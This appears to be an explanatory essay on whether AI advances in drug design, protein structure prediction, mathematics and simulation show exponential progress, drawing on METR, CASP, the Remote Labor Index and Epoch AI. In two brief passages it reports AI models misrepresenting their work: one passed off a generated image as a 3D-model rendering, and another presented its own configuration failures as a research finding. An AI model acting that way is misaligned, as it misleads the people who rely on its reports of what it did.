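# Whether AI's advances in drug design and large-scale simulation show exponential progress

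## What "exponential progress" claims

Exponential progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that some measure of AI capability grows by the same factor in every equal period, such as doubling every seven months or tripling every year. Company heads, researchers and journalists often describe AI progress as exponential, and much of the public case for this comes from science. AI systems now predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, propose molecules for new drugs and forecast storms, often faster or more accurately than earlier methods. Many people conclude from these successes that AI in general is improving exponentially.

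In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for its protein work, says AI is on "some kind of exponential curve of improvement". DeepMind's protein model, AlphaFold, predicted the structures of 200 million proteins in one year, according to the article, when mapping a single protein could take years. Hassabis expects AI to cut the time needed to design a drug from about ten years to months or even weeks. According to Fortune (2026), he regards AlphaFold as a proof of concept and believes that computer simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient". However, he attributes the exponential curve to the attention, resources and talent that success draws into the field, which add to the progress, rather than to these examples from drug design and simulation.

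Other writers infer growth directly from successes. Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay written with an AI model's help, discusses Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind. The company's newest system roughly doubled AlphaFold's accuracy on hard cases of ligand binding (a ligand is a small molecule that attaches to a protein), while the company's first human trials slipped by about a year. Shimabukuro interprets that one doubling as acceleration. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and concludes that AI has clearly crossed a threshold.

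### Level, rate and acceleration

These arguments mix three separate claims. A claim about level compares an AI system with people, or with an older method, on one kind of task at one date. For example, AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape sooner than a laboratory can determine it. A claim about rate describes change over time, and the rate is exponential if capability grows by a constant factor each year. A claim about acceleration is stronger, because it means the yearly factor is itself rising and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

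A single comparison with an older method does not show how fast a system is improving. A weather model that beats the older method by 10 per cent may have gained its lead in one jump and not improved since, or it may be improving a little every year, or halving its errors every year. In *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules*, Ben-Tal (2026) judges that research on proteins and other large molecules advanced more in the last five years than in the five decades before, but allows that the field may have reached a plateau.

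An AI system's abilities can also grow fast while still being limited. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two seconds, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Even after that task length doubles many times, a system that started there can remain far behind a competent adult.

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, so its percentage growth rate does not increase. People still describe a sequence such as 1, 2, 4, 8 as speeding up because its gains increase from 1 to 2 to 4. Increasing gains do not by themselves make a trend exponential. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 also gain more at every step, but their growth factor falls from 4 to 2.25 to about 1.8.

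In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs that discovery has sped up. It found that people had used AI in 2026 to solve three problems from well-known lists of open mathematical questions, and called this weak evidence. Solutions to the much longer list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős seem to have sped up, but METR found it hard to establish the earlier rate. It saw no clear acceleration in the discovery of optimizations. These findings date from August 2026, before the results that VentureBeat lists, so a newer count could look different.

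The best-known current claim of acceleration is based on other data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports METR's later estimate that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as before.

### Four growth curves

Let x stand for capability on some scale, x₀ for its starting value and t for time in years.

- Linear growth adds a fixed amount a every year: x = x₀ + a·t.
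- Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor every year: x = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time.
- Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve: x = K / (1 + b·e^(−r·t)). K is the ceiling, b fixes the starting value, r sets the steepness and e is about 2.718. The curve starts almost exponentially, passes its steepest point (the inflection point) at half the ceiling and then levels off.
- Faster-than-exponential growth has several forms. The usual example is hyperbolic growth, x = A / (c − t), where A sets the scale and x becomes infinite at the date c.

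In the table below, all four curves start at 1 and stand at 1.2 a year later.

| Curve | Example | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 0.2t | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Exponential | 1.2^t | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38.3 |
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 10 / (1 + 9e^(−0.205t)) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 / (6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | infinite in year 6 | none |

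The exponential and logistic rows differ by only about 5 per cent in year 5, but by year 20 the exponential value is more than four times the logistic one. A few years of data can therefore fit both curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's data, which METR itself reads as exponential.

The hyperbolic example takes three years to double the first time, 18 months the second and nine months the third. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define hyperbolic growth as growth whose rate rises with the quantity that is growing. They think AI could grow this way if AI systems sped up the research that produces better AI systems. They also note that in finite systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before it reaches infinity, which gives an S-shaped curve again.

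### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 10 minutes is as tall as the step from 10 minutes to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log x = log x₀ + (log 2 / T)·t, which is a straight line whose slope depends only on the doubling time T. On the same chart, linear growth bends towards the horizontal, hyperbolic growth bends upwards, and logistic growth starts nearly straight and then flattens.

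The most cited chart of this kind, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, plots each language model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox identifies a doubling time of about seven months, and a faster one of about three and a half months from 2024, when reasoning models (language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering) arrived. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cautions that the newest points have such wide margins of error that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artifact.

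The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives about 1.71 doublings a year (12/7), and 2^1.71 is about 3.3. For models since 2023, METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days, which gives about 2.79 doublings a year (365/131) and a factor of about 6.9. Fox's three and a half months is about 105 days, which gives 3.48 doublings a year and a factor of about 11.

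Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so seemingly modest differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over three years, the same three doubling times multiply the starting value by about 35, 330 and 1,400. Rounding also makes a small difference. METR describes its long-run estimate of 196 days as seven months, but it is closer to six and a half, which gives a yearly factor of 3.6 instead of 3.3.

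In METR's data, the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) correctly converts a seven-month doubling into more than a tripling each year, but it then describes AI systems as "over three times more capable each year" and projects them to be roughly 5,000 times more capable than OpenAI's model GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is right, since 5,000 is about 12.3 doublings, or a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. But a model that can handle four-hour tasks has twice the time horizon of one that can handle two-hour tasks, and calling it twice as capable assumes that capability is proportional to time horizon.

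Inputs can also grow exponentially without capability doing the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Capability would grow linearly if each tenfold increase added the same amount, and tenfold a year if it were proportional to effective compute. They consider either outcome possible, and anything in between.

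### Benchmarks, baselines and saturation

Drawing any of these curves requires a measure. In AI this is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores no longer separate them. Researchers then replace it with a harder one, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

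*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* illustrates the consequence with a chart of many such tests. In 2013, someone might have used speech-recognition scores to estimate the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Rapid gains on separate benchmarks do not add up to one long trend. A high score also doesn't guarantee much outside the test. By 2018, language models had passed human performance on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

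Percentage scores also have a ceiling. A system at 60 per cent cannot double its score, so its curve must flatten near the top whatever happens to the underlying ability. Time horizons are measured in hours, which have no upper bound, but the tasks used to measure them have a maximum length. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Mollick (2026) writes in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that "we are living in an exponential", but also that METR's benchmark "ran out".

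A claim about level also needs a baseline, the older method or human performance that researchers compare the new system with. Some baselines are less reliable than others. Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* describes Biomni, an AI research assistant for biology, which analysed 458 files from wearable sensors in under an hour, compared with the 60 hours the researchers estimate people would need. In Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*, the biotech firm Insilico Medicine reports taking 18 months to reach a drug candidate on one project, compared with an industry norm of four and a half years.

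METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks. They know less about the background than an employee would, so METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long. That would inflate every model's time horizon. But if it inflated them all by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart would shift upwards without changing slope, so the doubling time would stay the same.

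The choice of tasks may be a bigger problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work are shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that at OpenAI their length has grown more slowly. If Naam is right, benchmarks overstate both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

### Specialised and general-purpose systems

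AlphaFold does one kind of task, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Drug-design models are similarly narrow. At Insilico, one model looked for a protein to target in a lung disease, and a second proposed molecules that would bind to it. AI weather models are also specialised. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, can write code, answer questions and summarise papers, and companies increasingly run such models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice-president of science, makes a similar distinction between AlphaFold and the company's "more general" systems for generating scientific hypotheses in Deccan Chronicle's *Modern AI Tools Cutting Research Time, Says Google DeepMind Official*.

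Most of the famous successes in drug design and simulation come from specialised systems, while most of the capability trends come from tests of general-purpose language models. METR's time horizons, for example, are based mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so they don't measure the accuracy of protein models such as AlphaFold.

Some connection is plausible because Insilico built on transformers, the type of neural network that underlies language models, and all of these systems benefit from cheaper computing. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though at different absolute levels. Fox's list of these areas includes mathematics, science, computer use and autonomous driving, but not protein prediction or weather forecasting.

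News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives a reason why a lead in one area may not carry over to another. Coding, mathematics and weather forecasting have plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers, while curing cancer depends on experiments in living systems that take years to respond.

General-purpose systems have begun to produce laboratory results of their own, which makes the division less clear than it was. Robin, a semi-autonomous research system, reviewed 551 papers in 30 minutes and suggested treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Human researchers tested several, and two helped cells from the back of the eye clear waste. It is still unknown whether either drug would preserve sight.

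## Why a run of successes does not fix a growth rate

How quickly AI successes accumulate depends on how fast the systems improve and how many tasks lie just above their current level. A list of successes doesn't show how much each factor contributed, so its growth can look explosive when progress is steady or stalled when progress is rapid.

### A model of threshold crossings

Take 100 narrow domains, such as predicting protein shapes or forecasting storms. Each has a threshold, meaning the level of ability at which an AI system matches human experts. Suppose that the thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About two-thirds of them then lie between 40 and 60, and only two or so lie below 30. An AI starts at level 30 and gains exactly 5 points a year. After t years, the number of domains it has passed is

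N(t) = 100 · Φ((30 + 5t − 50) / 10)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean.

| Year | AI level | Domains passed | New that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2 | |
| 1 | 35 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 45 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 19 |
| 5 | 55 | 69 | 19 |
| 6 | 60 | 84 | 15 |
| 7 | 65 | 93 | 9 |
| 8 | 70 | 98 | 5 |

The AI improves at the same rate throughout, but for the first four years each year brings more new successes than the one before. This happens because the AI's level is moving toward the middle of the bell curve, where the thresholds are closest together and each extra point passes more domains. Someone who knew only the totals for years 0 and 4 would calculate that the count more than doubles every year. Later the thresholds thin out and the total flattens.

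The number of thresholds the AI crosses per year is its speed (in points per year) multiplied by the density of thresholds at its current level (in domains per point). The density is about half a domain per point at level 30 and about four at level 50, so the pace of new successes rises about sevenfold while the speed stays at 5 points per year. An observer would need to know the density to infer the speed from the successes, and nobody has a list of all the domains with their thresholds.

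AIs that improve at very different rates can therefore produce the same record of successes. In the table below, the steady AI is paired with the bell curve, the accelerating AI with evenly spaced thresholds (one per point), and the slowing AI, whose gain halves each year, with thresholds that crowd together just below level 49.

| Year | Domains passed | Level of steady AI | Level of accelerating AI | Level of slowing AI |
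|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 7 | 35 | 7 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 16 | 45 |
| 3 | 31 | 45 | 31 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48.75 |

Gaps between thresholds produce the opposite illusion. Suppose that 50 thresholds lie between 30 and 40 and the other 50 between 80 and 90. An AI that gains 10 points a year passes the first 50 domains in a year. Its speed then doubles to 20 points a year, but it passes no domains for the next two years. Anyone counting successes would report a stall, although the AI is improving twice as fast. It then passes the other 50 domains in six months.

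The same effect can occur within a single benchmark if its problems are of similar difficulty. If the standard deviation of difficulty is 2 instead of 10, an AI that moves from level 47.5 to 52.5 in one year raises its score from 11 to 89 per cent. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose by about this much in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, while an earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10 per cent at the start of the year. Either very fast progress or moderate progress through a narrow range of difficulty would explain that rise.

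The model shows only that steady and exponential progress would both produce a surge of successes. It does not make steady progress the more likely of the two.

### How successes get onto the list

The model assumes that everyone sees all 100 domains. But people hear mostly about the ones an AI has passed, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they fail to solve. According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's launch material for Claude Fable 5.2 included solutions to two open problems in theoretical physics. How much those two solutions show about the model depends on how many problems the company tried. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in a large collection, trying 100 of them produces one solution on average, and trying 1,000 produces ten. The number of announced solutions can therefore rise tenfold with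 no change in the model, because more people are trying.

Companies also choose which comparisons to publish. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra as somewhat selected to look favourable, and notes that some include only OpenAI's own models.

Writers often pick domains after the results are in. In year 4 of the model, a writer who wants examples of AI beating experts can choose from 50 domains and need not mention the other 50. Many of the domains that supply examples have answers that are easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) tentatively estimates that public models can succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. An essay that drew its examples only from such tasks would make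 AI look much better at other tasks than it is.

Each success also has its own measure. A proof is right or wrong, a cipher solution may be impressive because nobody had been able to read the text for centuries, and a weather model is judged by whether its error is smaller than an older model's. In fluid simulation, some comparisons use a weak older method, which makes the AI's lead look larger. These results have no common unit, so plotting them over time does not give a meaningful growth rate.

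### The mathematical proofs and ciphers of 2026

The problems AI helped solve in autumn 2026 were unusually hard. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that, under a smooth outside force, solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month. The same day Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. That proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

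People also used general-purpose models to read dozens of historical ciphers that earlier attempts had failed to break. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, 2026) describes how an engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped crack most of the list since mid-September.

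A defender of the exponential reading can fairly object that selection effects don't explain away results like these. Nobody chose the problems after seeing the results. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are both on the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2000 list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and Tomokiyo's list existed before the models that solved it. Extra attempts also help little when each has almost no chance of success, and a lucky guess cannot pass a line-by-line check of a proof.

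The objection is a good argument that AI's level of ability is high. A system that helps settle problems that generations of specialists failed to solve is very capable in those fields, even when a mathematician guides the approach, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Success in both number theory and reading old handwriting is also evidence of breadth, although people or computers can check the answers in both fields.

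A run of successes is much weaker evidence of how fast ability is growing than of whether it is growing. Together with the FrontierMath scores, the proofs show that mathematical ability rose during 2026, but not by what factor, or whether it rose faster than in 2025. The effort behind the proofs is also hard to compare with earlier attempts. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is equivalent to one agent working continuously for about 100 years, and a company that had used the same model for a hundredth of that work might have found nothing. Similarly, most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list were solved within weeks, which could mean that ability leapt, that the ciphers were similarly difficult, or that many people began trying at once.

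### Tests with a fixed denominator

A test that counts failures as well as successes removes most of the selection bias. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents 240 freelance projects that paid professionals have already completed, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

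The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 about eight months later. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's table gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

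This is strong evidence of rapid improvement across many kinds of paid work. It still doesn't settle whether the improvement is exponential, because each project is a threshold and the score counts crossings. The answer depends on how one reads the three scores:

- In percentage points, the monthly gain tripled, from about 1.7 over the first eight months to about 5 over the next five.
- In multiples, growth slowed a little. The score first doubled about every three months and then about every three and a half. One more rise like the last would take it past 100 per cent.
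- If the projects' difficulties follow a bell curve, as in the model, the AI level rose by about 0.12 standard deviations a month and then by about 0.16, a modest acceleration.

The calculated rise also depends heavily on the small number of projects completed at the start. A score of 2.5 per cent means six projects out of 240, and 41.3 per cent means 99, which is a 16-fold rise. If the first agent had completed four projects, the rise would have been 25-fold, and if it had completed eight, 12-fold.

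Some of the early gain came from how the evaluators ran the models. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety added tools for operating graphical software and a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the work or the budget is spent. It allowed up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the newer scores a better measure of what the models can do, but harder to compare with the older scores.

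The Center's experiment with an automated judge shows how easily a measurement method can exaggerate growth. The Center tuned an AI judge to agree with human evaluators on four earlier models, which had a combined score of 3.3 per cent, then applied it to two newer models. Human evaluators gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores of 6.3 and 8.3 per cent, while the AI judge gave them 17.9 and 18.8. A chart of the judge's scores would have shown a more than fivefold rise, compared with a rise of about two to two and a half times in the human scores. One cause was that the judge had trouble opening and inspecting the files. GPT-5.5 had presented a generated picture as a rendering of its 3D model of a bathroom, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the model.

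The index also undermines the threshold model's assumption that an AI has a single level of ability. If that were true and longer projects were harder, success would fall as the time a professional needs rises, but it does not. The models still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, yet they finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. A burst of successes may therefore come from one improvement that helps with every kind of task or from several unrelated improvements, and a single growth rate would describe only the first case well.

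Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test on its own work. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to employees, and only a score of 100 per cent would justify handing a task over. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent in October 2026 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study.

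The group repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. The gap between thresholds appeared again. The best average was 17 points higher than a month earlier, but the number of tasks at the full standard was still zero, so counting only tasks fit to hand over would have shown no progress.

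However, the zero partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October trial, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* explains that in an earlier trial, in February, the researcher Anson Ho also picked three tasks that would be relatively difficult for AI, and the models failed all three. An honest series has to include both the failures that announcements leave out and the successes that are lost when a test drops tasks once models pass them.

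### Milestones fixed in advance

Successes are better evidence about speed when experts write the list first, predict a date for each item, and later compare the predicted dates with the actual ones. The predictions give a rough idea of how far apart the thresholds lie, which the list alone does not. In the model, an expert who knew the thresholds and expected 5 points a year would have predicted the 19 successes of year 4, so their arrival on time would be evidence of steady progress. Only successes ahead of schedule would suggest that progress was faster than expected, and only a steadily widening lead would suggest that it was accelerating beyond the experts' expectations.

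Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers about progress in AI since 2016. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the first survey's predictions about narrow tasks after almost seven years. The experts' median forecasts implied that nine milestones should have happened by then, and Levermore judged that ten had. He also computed a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of the analysis.

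Levermore found that the experts' score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every milestone later by a factor of 1.5. It would have worsened by about as much if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. Progress on these tasks up to early 2023 therefore ran close to the pace that researchers had expected in 2016. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reaches a similar result by counting, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. AI won at poker in 2019, the predicted year, and learned to explain its moves in a computer game in 2022, four years ahead of the prediction.

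A dozen or so milestones are a small sample, and Levermore could count only public achievements. Both checks also predate nearly all the models discussed above, so they cannot show an acceleration since 2023.

Researchers came to expect faster progress. In 2016 they gave an even chance that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, but in a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the date was 2034. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. They gave an even chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the same team's survey the year before. These shifts show a change of opinion, and the same announcements that mislead the public can influence researchers too.

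The 2024 paper also contains new dated milestones. Its respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, create a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. If models can already complete software projects that would take a person months, the first and third have probably arrived early. To score the forecasts properly, someone would need to test every milestone on the list, including those that nobody has announced reaching.

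The choice of forecasters also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey with questions fixed in advance, about half on benchmarks related to AI research and the rest on real-world effects such as revenue and cyberattacks. The survey's organisers recruited participants mainly through posts on X and an AI newsletter, and respondents tended to be junior and to expect powerful AI fairly soon. Progress that this group finds slow could still be faster than most AI researchers expected.

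## Blind and laboratory tests of AI in molecular design

Biologists have run a blind test of protein structure prediction every two years since 1994. The results include failures as well as successes. Because the test began long before AlphaFold, it provides one of the longest records of measured progress in any narrow domain of AI. Laboratory tests of molecules designed by AI are newer and much harder to compare with one another.

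### The steps of early drug design

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Before any testing in animals or people, drug designers go through four steps:

1. They choose a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease.
2. They work out the target's shape, which determines what can attach to it. The conventional method is to crystallise the protein and analyse how X-rays scatter off it, which is expensive, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains.
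3. They find or generate a molecule that fits the target. This can be a small molecule, as in most pills, or an antibody, a much larger protein of the kind the immune system makes.
4. They make the molecule and measure whether it binds, and how tightly.

AI now contributes to every step of molecular design except the final measurement. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Mao and Yan, 2026) describes neural networks that predict protein shapes, generate new molecules and estimate how strongly a molecule will bind. Laboratory tests are needed to confirm that it binds, and clinical trials to show whether it helps patients.

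### How CASP works

In the early 1990s, several research groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein shapes, but their methods did not work nearly as well in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some groups may have been "predicting" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists set up CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to rule this out.

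Laboratories tell the CASP organisers about proteins whose structures they have solved but not published, or are about to solve. The organisers release only the amino acid sequences. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit a predicted structure, and automatic servers have 72 hours, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which group made each one.

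The main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its correct position. Then

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its atoms within the four distances scores 70. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale: about 20 is a random guess, 50 has the right overall fold, 70 is accurate both overall and locally, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a structure built from experimental data.

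### Thirty years of scores for single proteins

| Year | Round | Best score, all proteins | Best score, hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | CASP1 | 47 | close to random |
| 2002 | CASP5 | about 60 | – |
| 2016 | CASP12 | about 60 | about 40 |
| 2018 | CASP13 | more than 10 per cent higher | under 60 |
| 2020 | CASP14 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| 2022 | CASP15 | small further gain | series ends |
| 2024 | CASP16 | almost no further gain | – |

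The overall scores up to 2020 are from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, and the scores for the hardest proteins since 2016 are from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020). The last two rows are based on *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025).

Reported scores depend on how they are calculated. For the hardest proteins, CASP itself reports 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018, averaging the scores of the best submission from any group for each protein. The proteins also change every round. Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues explain in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* that the assessors stopped separating the hardest proteins from the rest in 2022 because AlphaFold 2 had done so well on both.

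Whichever numbers one uses, scores rose slowly until 2002, barely changed for 14 years, rose sharply between 2016 and 2020, and then leveled off near the maximum.

GDT scores cannot exceed 100, so they cannot keep growing exponentially, but the shortfall from 100 could shrink exponentially, halving at regular intervals. The shortfall fell from 53 points to about 40 between 1994 and 2002, a pace at which it would halve in about 20 years. It then barely changed until 2016. Between 2016 and 2020 it fell from about 40 points to 7.6, halving roughly every 20 months. At that pace, the score would have passed 98 by 2024, but the gains had almost stopped.

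CASP has had more than enough rounds to rule out a constant rate of improvement, but only three (2016, 2018 and 2020) can be used to estimate the speed of the jump. That speed is weak evidence of what comes after the jump. Our World in Data (2022) charts CASP's top accuracy from 2006 to 2020, ending at the highest point of the rise and omitting the plateau that followed.

Two changes of method account for most of the jump. When two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across related species, the amino acids at those positions probably touch. Researchers had tried to use this clue since CASP began, and better statistics made it useful from about 2010. Deep learning then turned these clues into estimates of distance, which raised the 2018 scores. The first version of AlphaFold won that round but had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. AlphaFold 2 replaced the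 separate steps with a single network trained to go from sequence to finished structure. In 2020 other groups beat it on only four of 96 scored units (whole proteins or parts of them).

The result was so far ahead that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unnamed group had either nearly solved the problem or "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues checked using a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They had X-ray data for it but had failed to solve its structure for almost a decade, so there was no answer to leak. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, they solved it readily.

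The plateau after 2020 is partly a limit of the test. Laboratory structures contain errors too, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that for most single proteins the predictions now agree with experiment as closely as those errors allow. Even a method that improved tenfold could therefore hardly raise its score. In a few cases the predictions have helped laboratories correct their own structures. The methods did keep getting more reliable after 2020. Fewer proteins had poor predictions in 2024, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that the best prediction had the right fold in every case.

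CASP17, the 2026 round, stopped accepting predictions on 11 September, according to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026), and its conference opened in Rome on 30 November. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers. Measuring how much the best method has improved since 2024 would require scores on comparable proteins, in addition to the 2026 rankings.

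Comparable proteins will also be harder to find, because after the plateau CASP chose to focus on areas where deep learning is not yet adequate. That makes the test more useful to biologists, but a lower average score in 2026 could simply reflect harder problems.

### Complexes, RNA and drug-like molecules

AI does not appear to be improving at one rate across molecular biology. If it were, CASP's other categories should all have followed single-protein prediction upwards after a similar delay, but only one did.

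Predictions of protein complexes, in which two or more protein chains fit together, also improved sharply, one round later. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers produced at least one successful prediction for 31 per cent of the complexes in 2020 and for 90 per cent in 2022. The increase came from a version of AlphaFold that DeepMind had retrained on complexes. A successful prediction is one that passes 0.5 on each of four similarity scores that run up to 1, which is a fairly low bar. The 2024 round brought a moderate improvement, some of which may have come from easier targets, but the leading groups could predict only slightly more than half of the 40 complexes to high accuracy. The three rounds show a large gain followed by a smaller one, but they are too few to estimate a growth rate.

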